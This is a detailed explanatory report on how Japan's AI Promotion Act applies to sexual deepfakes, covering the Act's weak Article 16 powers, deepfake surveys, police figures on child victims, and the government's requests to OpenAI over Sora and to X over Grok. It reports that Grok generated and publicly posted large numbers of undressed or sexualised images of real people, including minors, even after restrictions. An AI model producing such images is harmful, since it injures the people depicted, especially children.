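# Japan's use of the AI Promotion Act against sexual deepfakes and other generative AI harms

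## What the AI Promotion Act lets the government do about a harm

In January 2026 Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for AI strategy, said the government had asked the social network X to immediately improve its AI system Grok, which could produce sexualised images, and that X had not replied (The Vibes, *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns*, 2026). Japan already had a general law on AI by then, the AI Promotion Act. It lets the government study such a harm and advise the company behind it, but not fine the company or order it to do anything.

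The law is Act No. 53 of 2025, whose full title describes it as an act to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The Japanese press calls it the AI law. The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 28 February 2025, according to *Reading the New AI Law* (2025) by Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who had sat on the government's study group on AI legislation. The Diet passed it on 28 May, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Outline of the AI Act*. Most of it took effect on 4 June, including Articles 7 and 16, which matter most when someone suffers a harm. The chapters on a national AI plan and a new AI Strategy Headquarters took effect on 1 September, which brought the law fully into force, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Act* page.

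The Act exists to promote AI, and its stated purpose, in Article 1, is to improve citizens' lives and help the economy develop soundly. The Cabinet Office gives two reasons for having it: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many people worry about the risks. The Cabinet Office's *Bill on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilization of AI-related Technology* (2025), a January paper that explains the draft clause by clause to the office that vets government bills, treats these as one problem. It argues that fear of crime, leaks and infringement keeps people away from AI, and that low use then makes Japan less competitive. On this view, dealing with harm is part of getting people to use the technology. The paper cites a 2024 poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety, while about 70% of those who had never used it felt the reverse.

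### Who acts under the Act

The AI Strategy Headquarters sits under the cabinet (Article 19). The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member (Articles 22 to 24). Its tasks are to draft and advance the national AI plan and to coordinate important policies; Article 20, which lists these tasks, does not include investigating companies. The Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and coordinates between ministries, does the Headquarters' staff work (Article 26).

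Article 16, the provision on harms, gives its tasks to "the national government" without naming an office, so any ministry could in principle act under it. The drafters expected the Cabinet Office mainly to make sure the other ministries' AI policies progressed, and wrote that this part of its work did not involve carrying out policies itself. The Act therefore does not create a regulator with its own investigators and complaints procedure.

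### Article 16, step by step

The article is headed "Research and Study" and is one long sentence in the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025).

The government first gathers information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad. The drafters had in mind questionnaires to companies and public bodies. The government is also to "analyze cases where the citizens' rights and interests are infringed" through AI, and to consider countermeasures. The Act also covers any other study that helps to promote AI. "Based on the results", the government gives guidance, advice or information to research institutes, businesses and "other people", or takes "other necessary measures".

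For a case to qualify for analysis, someone must have developed or used AI for a wrongful purpose or by an inappropriate method, and citizens' rights or interests must have been harmed. The Act defines neither condition. Article 3(4) comes closest, listing use in crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to people's peaceful daily lives and their rights and interests. It doesn't name sexual deepfakes (sexual images or videos of real people, made or altered with AI without their consent), but they easily fit the open-ended last item.

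It is less obvious whether Article 16 also covers the company that supplies the tool, but the drafters' examples suggest that it may. Their example of a wrongful purpose in use is a fraudster who generates another person's voice. Their example of an inappropriate method in development is a developer who knowingly trains a system on a pirate site and neglects to stop it from producing close copies of existing works. The second example concerns missing safeguards and involves no bad intent towards anyone in particular. By the same reasoning, a person who uses an image tool to make a fake nude of a classmate has a wrongful purpose, and a company that ships the tool without adequate safeguards may be using an inappropriate method. The government can therefore study both, although the drafters did not apply this reasoning to sexual images.

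Guidance under Article 16 is based on the results of a study. On a strict reading, a minister who asks a company to fix a product before the government has studied the case is making an ordinary request, which has no added legal force and can be made without a special law.

The drafters' examples of "other necessary measures" were warning people about cases that might infringe their rights, working out policies to promote AI, and reviewing existing rules. These are much milder than the phrase suggests and do not appear to include fines or binding orders. The experts who prepared the law had also insisted that any regulation affecting people's rights must be clear.

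### What companies owe the government

Article 7 covers anyone who develops or offers AI products or services, or who intends to use AI in business. These businesses "must cooperate" with the measures the state carries out under Article 4, which sets out the state's general responsibility for AI policy. Research institutes and ordinary citizens need only endeavour to cooperate (Articles 6 and 8). The drafters justified the difference by the role of businesses in bringing research into everyday life. *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers, describes Article 7 as in effect the only one of the Act's 28 articles addressed to companies.

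Article 7 requires companies, in general terms, to cooperate with the state's measures. An Article 16 study of a harm is one of those measures, so companies must cooperate with it, although Article 16 itself does not oblige them to answer questions. Neither article specifies what a company must hand over or by when.

Article 25 separately lets the Headquarters request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and other public bodies. If it finds this "particularly necessary", it may also ask anyone else to cooperate. The Japanese text uses a firmer verb for public bodies (*motomeru*, to request or call for) than for everyone else (*irai suru*, to ask as a favour or commission). The drafters took the arrangement from older laws, including the 2002 basic law on intellectual property, and expected the Headquarters to use the power to ask others for such things as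 hearings with outside experts. The Headquarters could also use that power to question a company, but it is a weak tool for getting answers from an unwilling one.

The Act sets no penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate. Under the Act, officials cannot fine the company, order it to improve, enter its offices or seize its documents. The company is still in breach of a statutory duty, which may concern its lawyers or customers, and the state can use other laws where they apply.

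On paper, foreign companies such as X and OpenAI are in the same position, because Article 7 makes no exception for them. But the Act does not expressly extend to businesses abroad or require them to appoint someone in Japan to deal with the government.

### Whether the government may name a company

The government planned to publicly name businesses involved in malicious uses of AI instead of penalizing them. Officials said on 20 January 2025 that the coming bill would allow this, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Disclose Names of Malicious AI Biz* (2025). According to the Japanese version of the report, the government would first investigate, then guide and advise the company directly, and could then publish its name. The bill would contain neither penalties nor improvement orders.

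The enacted text has no clause on publishing names. The only thing the Act expressly requires the government to make public is the national AI plan, in Article 18(4). The draft attached to the Cabinet Office's January 2025 paper already lacked a clause on names, so officials may have thought the general words of Article 16 were sufficient. That article lets the government provide information to "other people", which can include the public, and take "other necessary measures".

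The power to name a company therefore rests on an interpretation of Article 16 and on officials' stated intentions, which is a weaker basis than an express clause. The Act has no test for when a company's conduct is bad enough to justify naming it, and gives the company no right to a hearing beforehand. It also sets no point at which a refusal leads to naming, which makes the threat easier to ignore.

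### Existing law first: the answer of 27 May 2025

The day before the Diet passed the bill, Toshiko Takeya, a Komeito member, asked in the upper house's Cabinet Committee whether the bill contained measures that could prevent people from possessing AI-generated child pornography, or from using generative AI to supply such material and private sexual images. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister then responsible, replied for the government. Kokkai Marugoto Navi's *How Will the AI Act Deal with Sexual Deepfakes?*, a page on an unofficial guide to the Diet, quotes the exchange from the official record.

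Kiuchi answered that the government would first apply existing statutes, namely the Penal Code and the laws on child pornography and revenge pornography. Where existing law is hard to apply and citizens' rights and interests are at risk, the government expected to investigate under Article 16 and to give guidance, advice and information. He promised no new prohibition and did not say how quickly a victim could expect an image to be taken down.

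Kiuchi's answer differs from the statute in two ways. First, Article 16 does not require the government to wait until other laws have proved hard to apply. According to Jiji, officials had planned to write that limit into the bill, but the enacted law omits it. The limit is therefore only policy, and a later minister could drop it without amending the law. Second, Kiuchi spoke of cases where rights are at risk, whereas the clause on case analysis covers infringements that have already happened. This second difference probably doesn't matter, because the looser phrase about other studies can cover a harm that has not yet occurred.

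A month earlier, the House of Representatives Cabinet Committee had taken a similar position in its *Supplementary Resolution* (2025), which was attached to the bill. The committee singled out deepfake pornography, especially when it involves images of children. It called for strict enforcement of existing laws, protection for victims and stronger requests to site operators to delete illegal material. It also told the government to study how to make these measures more effective and to act on the findings.

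### Why the drafters left out penalties

Two government panels of academics, lawyers and business figures, the AI Strategy Council and the AI Study Group, set out the reasoning in their *Interim Report* (2025), completed on 4 February. They conceded the main argument for penalties, that a penalty lets a public authority compel people to follow a rule and so makes the rule more likely to work.

They weigh this against two drawbacks of hard law. It can hold back innovation in the field it governs, and it adapts slowly when the technology changes every few months. A rule that restricts people's rights has to be clear, so officials need time to settle its scope. Guidelines are quicker to write and revise, but they depend on companies' goodwill.

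The panels also wrote that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new regulation could make them hold back from research and new services more than the rule requires. Such caution would be a particular problem in Japan, where only 9.1% of individuals had used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China.

The panels therefore proposed a middle course. They argued that a legal duty can have some effect even without a penalty, because companies in Japan and abroad will adjust their conduct to it. Article 7 imposes a duty of this kind. Beyond that, the panels said, the state should respect companies' own efforts, rely on existing laws where there are any, and regulate only where voluntary action cannot be expected to deal with the problem. Their table of AI risks included pornographic deepfakes, with a list of existing laws beside them.

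The Cabinet Office's drafters modelled the AI Promotion Act on a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, one of a group of Japanese framework laws that set out principles, responsibilities, a national plan and a headquarters to oversee it. They also reasoned that non-binding guidelines would be enough because the international norms Japan had signed up to, chiefly those of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, did not require compulsion.

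These arguments are reasonable for a cautious Japanese manufacturer but much weaker for the companies most likely to be at issue. The panels observed that foreign businesses supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, and that distance can make it harder to get their cooperation. They recommended that the rules clearly cover these companies, and suggested going through a Japanese branch or representative where one exists. But the worry about excessive compliance concerns Japanese firms, so the only argument left for a company such as X is that a duty without a penalty will still influence it, and the panels offered no evidence for that.

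The panels cited an international survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use. The panels took this as support for having a law, but did not conclude that the law needed penalties.

The panels held that the state should regulate where voluntary effort fails, so a record of companies failing to cooperate would count in favour of regulation. The Act also obliges the government to review how it is working and take any measures the review shows to be necessary (Supplementary Provisions, Article 2). The drafters explained that these could include new legislation if unforeseen risks emerged. By November 2026 the government was planning to add penalties, as Nippon.com reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

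## The government's survey of sexual deepfakes and the law on images of minors

Sexual deepfakes were one of the first two subjects that the government studied under Article 16. The Cabinet Office presented its findings on 12 September 2025, at the first meeting of the AI Strategy Headquarters, together with a study of AI in hiring and staff appraisal. According to the Cabinet Office's slides, *Research and Study under the AI Act* (2025), officials had started work before the Headquarters existed. Article 16 was already in force by then.

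### What the survey found

The Cabinet Office wanted to know which AI apps could make sexual deepfakes (including child pornography), what harm the images were doing, and how they spread. Only two of its six slides cover the deepfake results, and they give little detail on method, omitting the survey's dates and how officials chose the apps.

Officials examined about 50 web apps reputed to make sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still could. The cloud providers hosting the others had judged that they breached the terms of use, and had either suspended them or advised the operators to stop offering the function. The few that still worked easily produced images and videos that looked just like real ones.

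The measure that worked against web apps was therefore private, and the slides do not attribute the result to any official action. But a cloud provider is an identifiable business that already enforces its own rules, so advice under Article 16 might be enough to make it act.

Apps that people download and run on their own computers are harder to deal with, because no cloud provider can cut them off. The Cabinet Office found at least 10,000 downloadable apps that generate images or video. It confirmed that some of them could make sexual deepfakes, but did not say how many. These apps take more effort and skill to use than web apps, but guides were circulating, and officials concluded that junior high and high school students could easily use them.

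To gauge the harm, the Cabinet Office counted stories about sexual deepfakes at five newspapers and a broadcaster, and found that they had increased over time. It also relied on a non-profit that supports victims of digital sexual abuse, which reported that it was learning of more cases and that the people depicted were now less often celebrities and more often members of the public. The number of cases rose in March and April, possibly because of misuse of school yearbooks, according to the slides. Japanese schools hold their graduations in March.

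### Limits of the survey, and what followed

Neither source measures how common the abuse is, because newspapers write more about a subject once it is in the news, and a support group hears from more victims as it becomes better known. The slides do not estimate the number of victims, images or perpetrators. Most sharing reportedly takes place in closed online communities, and the Cabinet Office conceded that it had probably missed some of what happens there.

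Officials also seem to have asked companies less about deepfakes than about hiring. They interviewed several developers and several employers for the hiring study, but the slides mention no interviews with the makers of deepfake apps or the cloud providers. The survey therefore did little to test whether companies would cooperate with an Article 16 study.

The government's survey found only a few web apps still able to make sexual deepfakes, but that finding may have become outdated quickly. A year later, in August 2026, advertisements for a web service that puts a person's face into pornographic videos spread on social media. Akiyama (2026), a blogger on the ITmedia site, reports that the operator claimed more than 300,000 users in total and that the service's web address dated from September 2023, though the age of the address does not prove that the service was working during the survey.

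The Cabinet Office promised to keep studying the problem with other ministries and to consider countermeasures. Another paper from the same meeting, *Matters for Future Consideration* (2025), lists the subjects of further Article 16 studies: how companies use AI, what AI developers do about safety, and cases in which AI harms people's rights. It gives the end of the year as the target for finishing the national AI plan and a set of guidelines, but sets no date for the studies. The government also had not said what findings would justify a new law. Kokkai Marugoto Navi points out that Minoru Kiuchi's answer in the Diet in May 2025 did not specify them.

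The government does not appear to have published another Article 16 survey of sexual deepfakes since its figures of September 2025. The clearest follow-up was a warning for schoolchildren. The National Police Agency prepared it after consulting the Cabinet Office, the children's agency and the education ministry, according to a notice from the Kumamoto police (2026) dated 19 January. On 12 March, in graduation season, the education ministry (2026) asked education boards and school operators across the country to use it. The ministry warned that pupils were misusing everyday school pictures, including those from school events and yearbooks, and that many of the perpetrators were pupils.

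### What the police have counted

Police figures are firmer but cover only victims under 18. The National Police Agency first released such data in December 2025, three months after the survey. Police handled 79 cases between January and September, and students at the victim's school were involved in more than half, according to Jiji Press' *Over Half of Deepfakes with Under-18 Victims Made by Classmates* (2025).

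Police handled 123 cases of child sexual deepfakes in the first half of 2026, up from 60 in the first half of 2025 and 114 in all of 2025, according to a Jiji story in Tuoi Tre News, *Child sexual deepfakes more than double in Japan in 1st half* (2026). Of the victims, 79 were in junior high school, 38 in high school and three in elementary school; police could not establish the background of the other three. In 83 cases, the suspects were classmates or other students at the same school. Seven cases involved people who had met the victim online, and in four a stranger had secretly photographed a child in public and altered the picture.

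Police learned of these cases through reports and requests for advice, so part of the rise may come from schools and parents who have learned to recognise the problem. Akiyama adds that police had confirmed the use of generative AI or an editing app in only some of the 123. But many victims never go to the police, or never find out. The National Police Agency's *Juvenile Delinquency and Sexual Harm to Children in 2025* (2026) also called for attention to hidden cases.

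The figures only partly support the yearbook explanation. *Some minors in Japan using AI to generate sexual images of peers* (Murakami, 2025), a report for the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper, also describes fakes made from yearbook and school-event photos. But if March and April were much worse than other months, the first half of 2025 should have had many more cases than the second half, and it had 60 against 54. Children may take months to discover and report a fake, which would blur any seasonal pattern.

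By the end of June 2026, police had referred only two suspects to prosecutors over the 123 cases, and other investigations were still open. The suspects' ages probably explain some of this, because Japan does not hold children under 14 criminally responsible and many junior high school students are younger than that.

### Where an altered photo falls in the criminal law

Kiuchi had said that existing criminal law would come first. That law has no general offence of making a sexual deepfake, so police have to fit each case into statutes written for other purposes.

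The strongest of these is the child pornography law, which defines a child as anyone under 18. It punishes people who make, share or publicly display sexual images of children, or who keep them for their own sexual interest. The law applies only to images of real children, as the Supreme Court confirmed in January 2020 in a case about computer graphics based on photographs of real girls. It therefore does not cover images of children invented by software, however realistic they are.

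An altered photo of a real pupil is harder to classify under the law. The face belongs to a real child but software generated the naked body, so a defendant could argue that the image doesn't show that child's body. Chiba Prefecture's newsletter for adults on online conduct warns that such images may break the child pornography law, and that making or possessing one may be a crime even if nobody shares it. Their legality depends on whether a court accepts them as depictions of the real child.

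Other laws apply mainly once someone shares the image. Article 175 of the Penal Code punishes the distribution and public display of obscene material. It applies whether or not the person shown is real, but the image must be explicit enough to count as obscene, and the offence protects public morals rather than the victim in particular. Defamation, under Article 230, fits the victim's injury better, since a convincing fake suggests that she posed naked. It requires publication, and prosecutors need a complaint from the victim. The 2014 law on revenge pornography fits poorly because it concerns sexual images that someone actually photographed or filmed.

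The result depends on who is in the picture and what the maker does with it:

| Person shown | Image made and kept privately | Image posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Real child | Possibly a child pornography offence | Possibly child pornography; also defamation, or obscenity if explicit enough |
| Real adult | Probably no offence | Defamation, or obscenity if explicit enough |
| Invented child | No child pornography offence | Obscenity, if explicit enough |

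The law protects real people least when someone uses an adult's photo privately. Akiyama quotes a lawyer who, in a news interview about the face-swapping service, thought that purely private use would probably not break current law.

Police applied these categories in a Tokyo case from August 2026. They arrested a 32-year-old company employee from Hyogo Prefecture on suspicion of publicly displaying child pornography and of defamation, according to a Kyodo story in the Saitama Shimbun, *Man Arrested on Suspicion of Posting Obscene AI Images* (2026). They also referred a 17-year-old high school student to prosecutors on suspicion of the same offenses, for asking the man to alter the images.

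One of the victims was a 12-year-old girl. The student had met the man on social media and asked him in February to alter pictures of the girl from sports events, according to Japan Today's *Man arrested for using AI to create nude images*. The altered images went to an online group of more than 1,000 members, where images of other female athletes, from elementary school to university age, also circulated. Police said the man had admitted the allegations. The group resembles the closed communities that the Cabinet Office had found hard to see into, and police evidently consider a group of that size public enough for a charge of public display.

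The man is also suspected of posting fake nudes of three women in their twenties. The Tokyo Reporter's *Hyogo man accused of creating AI deepfakes of female track athletes* (2026) links the defamation allegation to the women. Police therefore appear to have treated the same kind of alteration as child pornography in the girl's case and as defamation in the women's.

Even that division may not be clear-cut. The women were wearing their high school track uniforms in the original photos, so they may have been under 18 at the time. In its 2020 decision, the Supreme Court held that the person shown need not still be a child when someone makes the image. The news stories give no reason why police chose defamation for the women, and an arrest doesn't determine how a court would classify any of the images.

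The man used a commercial generative AI website that charged about 3,000 yen a month, according to the Tokyo Reporter. The case came five months after the government had found that few such services still worked. The news stories describe police action against the two users but do not mention any step against the site's operator. Criminal law can punish people who have used such a tool, but it is less suited to getting the tool changed. Guidance under the AI Promotion Act could in principle help with that.

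The Diet does not appear to have changed the child pornography law in 2026. Proposals to extend it to invented children have met objections based on freedom of expression, as the head of the charity Child Fund Japan explained in Nippon Research Center's *Protecting Children from Deepfake Pornography* (2025). He argued that requiring the child to be real is becoming unworkable because people can no longer tell whether the child in a picture exists. A narrower reform would exclude invented children and make clear that using a real child's face is enough for the law to apply. That would address much of the free expression objection and cover the typical school case.

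### Child Fund Japan's two surveys

Child Fund Japan proposed something similar in March 2026. It asked for a new test of what counts as depicting a real child, for example by extending the definition of child pornography to images that show part of a child's face or body. The proposal accompanied its *Public Attitudes to Generative AI and Violations of Children's Rights* (2026), a survey of 1,200 people aged 15 to 79. Interviewers left questionnaires at homes in 200 places across the country in January and February.

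When asked what the law's phrase about depicting a real child means, 62.0% of respondents chose an image in which either the face or part of the body is real, and another 20.9% chose one in which only the face is real. More than four in five would therefore count a real face on an artificial body. These answers suggest that the narrower reform would match what most people already think the law covers, though they don't establish the statute's legal meaning.

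A majority (59.3%) also wanted to ban all sexual content depicting children, whether or not the child exists, and a further 18.6% wanted a ban that covers altered images of real children. Only 10.3% preferred the present law. Support for the complete ban seems to have fallen from 72.0% in the charity's 2025 survey, but the comparison is unreliable. The three positions account for almost all the answers in 2025 but only 88% in 2026, which suggests that the charity changed the response options or that more people were undecided.

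When the charity asked more broadly what should be done, 46.8% of respondents wanted a law from the government and 43.7% wanted social media and app companies to restrict children's use of their services. The most common choice for preventing abuse by minors was better teaching at school about AI, social media and consent, at 61.4%. Only about half of respondents, and one in three girls and women aged 15 to 19, had heard of sexual deepfakes. The share who knew a child victim rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, but in a sample of this size that means from about four people to about eight.

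The second survey, Child Fund Japan's *Online Survey of Young People on Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), questioned 2,060 people aged 16 to 24 in May, half of them male and half female. Of these, 3.7% said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them while they were under 18. The charity compared this with 6% in a 2025 survey of 13- to 20-year-olds by Thorn, an American non-profit. About one in ten of Child Fund Japan's respondents personally knew someone who had experienced or taken part in such abuse as a minor, and 82.7% thought that the images harm the person shown.

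The rate was highest among 16- and 17-year-olds, at 6.1%, or 29 people out of 474. Japan has roughly two million people of that age, so even a hundredth of this rate would mean more than a thousand victims, compared with the 114 cases that police handled in 2025 involving children of all ages. An online panel is a weak basis for a national estimate, and some respondents may have misunderstood the question or counted a crude joke. But the gap is so wide that the police figures almost certainly miss most cases.

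Unexpectedly, 5.2% of males reported being targets, compared with 2.2% of females. The numbers are small, and respondents could report only fakes they knew about. If girls are less likely to find out about a fake, the true difference could be smaller or reversed.

The survey also gives a reason to expect that sexual deepfakes are under-reported. Two hundred adult respondents said that someone they met online had asked them for sexual images before they turned 18. Of these, 70.5% had told nobody, most often because they did not want to make a fuss. Among the women, the figure was 77.4%. These requests were for real images, but embarrassment and fear of making a fuss probably also stop victims of deepfakes from telling anyone.

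The charity's recommendations in August were mostly about education and support. It called for workshops instead of lectures, firmer coverage of sexual safety in the national curriculum, anonymous ways to seek help online, and teaching aimed at perpetrators and bystanders as well as victims. In March it had also asked social media and AI companies for stronger safeguards, including keeping child abuse images out of AI training data.

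## The requests to X over Grok and to OpenAI over Sora

In the months after the Act came fully into force, the government asked two foreign AI companies to change their products. It approached OpenAI in October 2025 over videos that resembled Japanese anime, and in January 2026 it disclosed a request to X over sexualised photos. Neither request appears to have been formal guidance under Article 16.

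### OpenAI and the anime videos

OpenAI released Sora 2, which turns a short written instruction into a high-definition video with sound, on 30 September 2025. Users soon made many clips that closely resembled *Dragon Ball*, *Bleach*, *Spirited Away* and other Japanese animation, according to The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2*. The Cabinet Office contacted the company on 6 October. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for both AI and intellectual property, disclosed this at a press conference on 10 October, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025).

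Kiuchi described the request in general terms that asked for little more than compliance with the law. Engadget's *Japan asks OpenAI not to infringe on 'irreplaceable' manga and anime content* quotes him as saying the government had asked OpenAI "not to engage in any actions that could constitute copyright infringement".

Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, was more specific in television remarks that The Japan Times (2025) reported on 16 October. He said the government had asked OpenAI to move from an opt-out system, in which users can generate a character until its owner objects, to an opt-in one, in which OpenAI needs the owner's permission first. The difference probably matters most to small studios and individual artists, who may not know that their characters are appearing in the app. The government had also asked OpenAI to let owners request deletion, and Taira thought owners should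 receive compensation when users generate their characters.

The legal basis for the request was weak. Some politicians pointed to Article 16, which The Decoder describes as a warning of possible legal action. That description overstates Article 16, which provides for study and advice. The request went through the government's intellectual property office, and none of these news stories calls it guidance under the Act or mentions an earlier study, which officials would hardly have had time for in six days. It was most likely an ordinary request and not a formal use of the new Act.

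OpenAI promised changes three days before the Cabinet Office's request. On 3 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that rights holders would get finer control over the use of their characters, similar to an opt-in system, and that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with them. He also remarked on how attached Sora's users were to Japanese content. Complaints from Japan may well have influenced him. Taira's remarks suggest that the government did not think the promise settled the matter.

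### The surge of altered photos on X

Grok was a more urgent problem because the people in the pictures were real. A user of X could ask the Grok account to alter a posted photo, and the account would post the result publicly. Requests to undress people rose from late December 2025.

In early January Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed 24 hours of images from the account. She identified about 6,700 an hour, or roughly 160,000 over the day, as sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Her count is worldwide and includes pictures that were merely suggestive, so it is a poor guide to the number of victims in Japan. But police investigating users one by one could not have kept up with images produced at this rate.

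By 2 January the Grok account had published pictures of minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating Grok's usage policy, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Reuters reported in *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* that a post from the account attributed this to lapses in safeguards and promised improvements. The post came from the chatbot, so it is weak evidence of what the company had decided to do.

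Elon Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Fortune (2026). That threat might deter some people, but it did not address the missing safeguards, which a growing number of governments wanted Musk to do more about.

### X's restrictions

X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers in the week before its main announcement. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called it "totally unacceptable" that Grok still made such images for anyone willing to pay, according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool*.

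The broader restrictions came on Wednesday 14 January, probably already the 15th in Japan. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to all X users, including paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). xAI also said it was using location to stop users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". It did not name those places, as Kaneko (2026) noted in Reuters's *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*.

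The location block may have had little effect in Japan. Japan has no general offence of making a sexual deepfake, and a picture of an adult in a bikini is unlikely to count as obscene. A company that blocks images only where they are illegal could therefore leave Japan out. Such a picture may still infringe the person's publicity rights or damage her reputation, but the victim usually has to take action herself after the picture has appeared.

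How much the ban on editing added depends on whether it applied everywhere. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) describes the restriction on undressed images of real people in general as applying only where such images are illegal. If so, users in Japan could still have made many of the images that the announcement seemed to ban.

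### The Cabinet Office's request

Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, spoke about Grok at a press conference on Friday 16 January, after the restrictions. The Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements and a plan for dealing with the problem. This was the first the public had heard of Japan's response, according to a Kyodo story carried by Bernama, *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). Officials also sent X written questions about how it prevents AI images from violating people's privacy and likeness rights, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). The full list of questions does not appear to be public.

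Onoda said that X had not yet responded. The news stories do not give the date of the request, so the significance of X's silence is hard to judge. If the Cabinet Office had written in the first week of January, X had ignored a government for more than a week during a scandal, but the silence meant very little if the request went out the day before Onoda spoke. Kwaak (2026), in *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action*, called Onoda's statement Japan's "sternest warning yet", which hints at earlier contact but doesn't date it.

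Kyodo reported that the government might issue guidance based on the AI law if it saw no improvement, so the request itself was less formal than guidance. This fits Article 16, where a study comes before any guidance.

The written questions may have been the start of an Article 16 study. Kaneko describes Japan as having begun to "probe" X, but neither that story nor Kyodo's links the questions to Article 16. The difference has some legal importance, because the Article 7 duty to cooperate covers an Article 16 study but less clearly covers an ordinary letter from officials. X's silence need not have delayed the government, because the Grok account posted its pictures publicly and officials could have studied them and issued guidance without the company's help.

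Onoda also said the government would promptly examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if the situation did not improve. The English reports do not make clear whether she meant guidance, action under another law or new legislation.

Officials had planned to name a company publicly only after investigating and advising it. Onoda named X before any guidance, as Kiuchi had done with OpenAI four days after contacting it. Naming the companies early informed the public quickly, but it used up one of the government's few threats. In X's case the threat was probably weak anyway, since newspapers around the world had been writing about Grok for two weeks.

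### How much credit Japan can take

Several governments had acted before X announced its main restrictions. France called some of the images "clearly illegal" on 2 January and raised a possible breach of European Union law. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, said on 5 January that it had made urgent contact with X, and it opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Cress and McMahon, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, 2026). By that day, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's Grok*, 2026).

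X's changes followed two days later. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) links them to a global backlash without singling out one country. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reports that Kendall gave some of the credit to Britain's Online Safety Act, which she said had provided "the tools to hold X to account in recent days". She had an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates fit her account, and X's promise to block images where they are illegal suggests that it was considering countries that ban them.

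Japan probably played only a small part in X's decision to impose the restrictions. Its request became public only after them, and Onoda did not report any reply that would connect the two. The best argument for a larger role is that X had tens of millions of users in Japan, according to Kyodo, and might have listened to a private complaint from a market of that size. But the Cabinet Office would have to have written before 14 January, and the published accounts don't establish that it did.

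X talked to at least one other government. Niamh Smyth, the Irish minister of state responsible for AI, met X executives and set out Ireland's legal protections, according to the Irish government's *Statement following meeting with X regarding AI generated explicit images*. X told her that it had stopped Grok on its platform from removing or reducing people's clothing anywhere in the world, Fox reported in *Minister says 'concerns remain over Grok' after meeting with X executives*. X has its European headquarters in Dublin, which may be why Smyth got a meeting. If X's assurance was accurate, people in Japan gained the same protection whether or not X ever answered the Cabinet Office. But that assurance covered only Grok within X, and people can also use Grok through a separate app and website.

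### Signs that the restrictions were incomplete

Grok had repeatedly generated sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent despite the safety curbs, according to *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation* (2026), a 3 February entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The entry also records an investigation by Britain's privacy regulator. It is a short summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated, so it is a poor guide to how often the curbs failed.

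Despite the January changes, the European Commission opened an inquiry into X on 26 January (Rankin, *EU*, Guardian, 2026). Ofcom continued its own investigation after Kendall had welcomed the changes.

The dispute continued in November 2026, when the US states of Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI. According to ITmedia NEWS's *SpaceXをオレゴン州とバージニア州が提訴 Grokの性的画像生成で* (2026), the states allege that Grok generated and spread child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who had not consented, and that the defendants disregarded safety in features such as Grok's "Spicy" mode and misled consumers. X's safety account replied that the company had strengthened its protections. Because these are allegations, and some may concern images from before the restrictions, they are better evidence that the January changes failed to satisfy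 the authorities than that Grok was still producing such images in November.

### What followed in Japan

It is unclear whether X answered the Cabinet Office. News coverage does not mention any guidance to X under Article 16, any published findings on Grok or any fuller account by Onoda in the Diet. The Act does not require officials to publish guidance or the results of a study, so they may have dealt with the company privately. In that case, the public cannot tell whether X complied or whether the government decided that the January restrictions were enough.

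Onoda seems to have taken the same approach to the next case. On 13 February she said the government would look into Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, over possible copyright infringement and inappropriate images, and planned to contact the company. This account comes from Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site relaying another outlet, so some details may be inaccurate.

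On 9 April Onoda attended a meeting of the government's expert panel on AI strategy, where two members discussed the weaknesses of Article 16. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, said the article provides only for gathering information on a voluntary basis, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. He was presumably describing how the duty to cooperate under Article 7 works in practice. He thought the government needed to make its guidance and advice more effective as AI became part of society's basic infrastructure. He also wanted more staff and expertise for Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body that evaluates AI systems, partly to help ministries deal with deepfakes and copyright.

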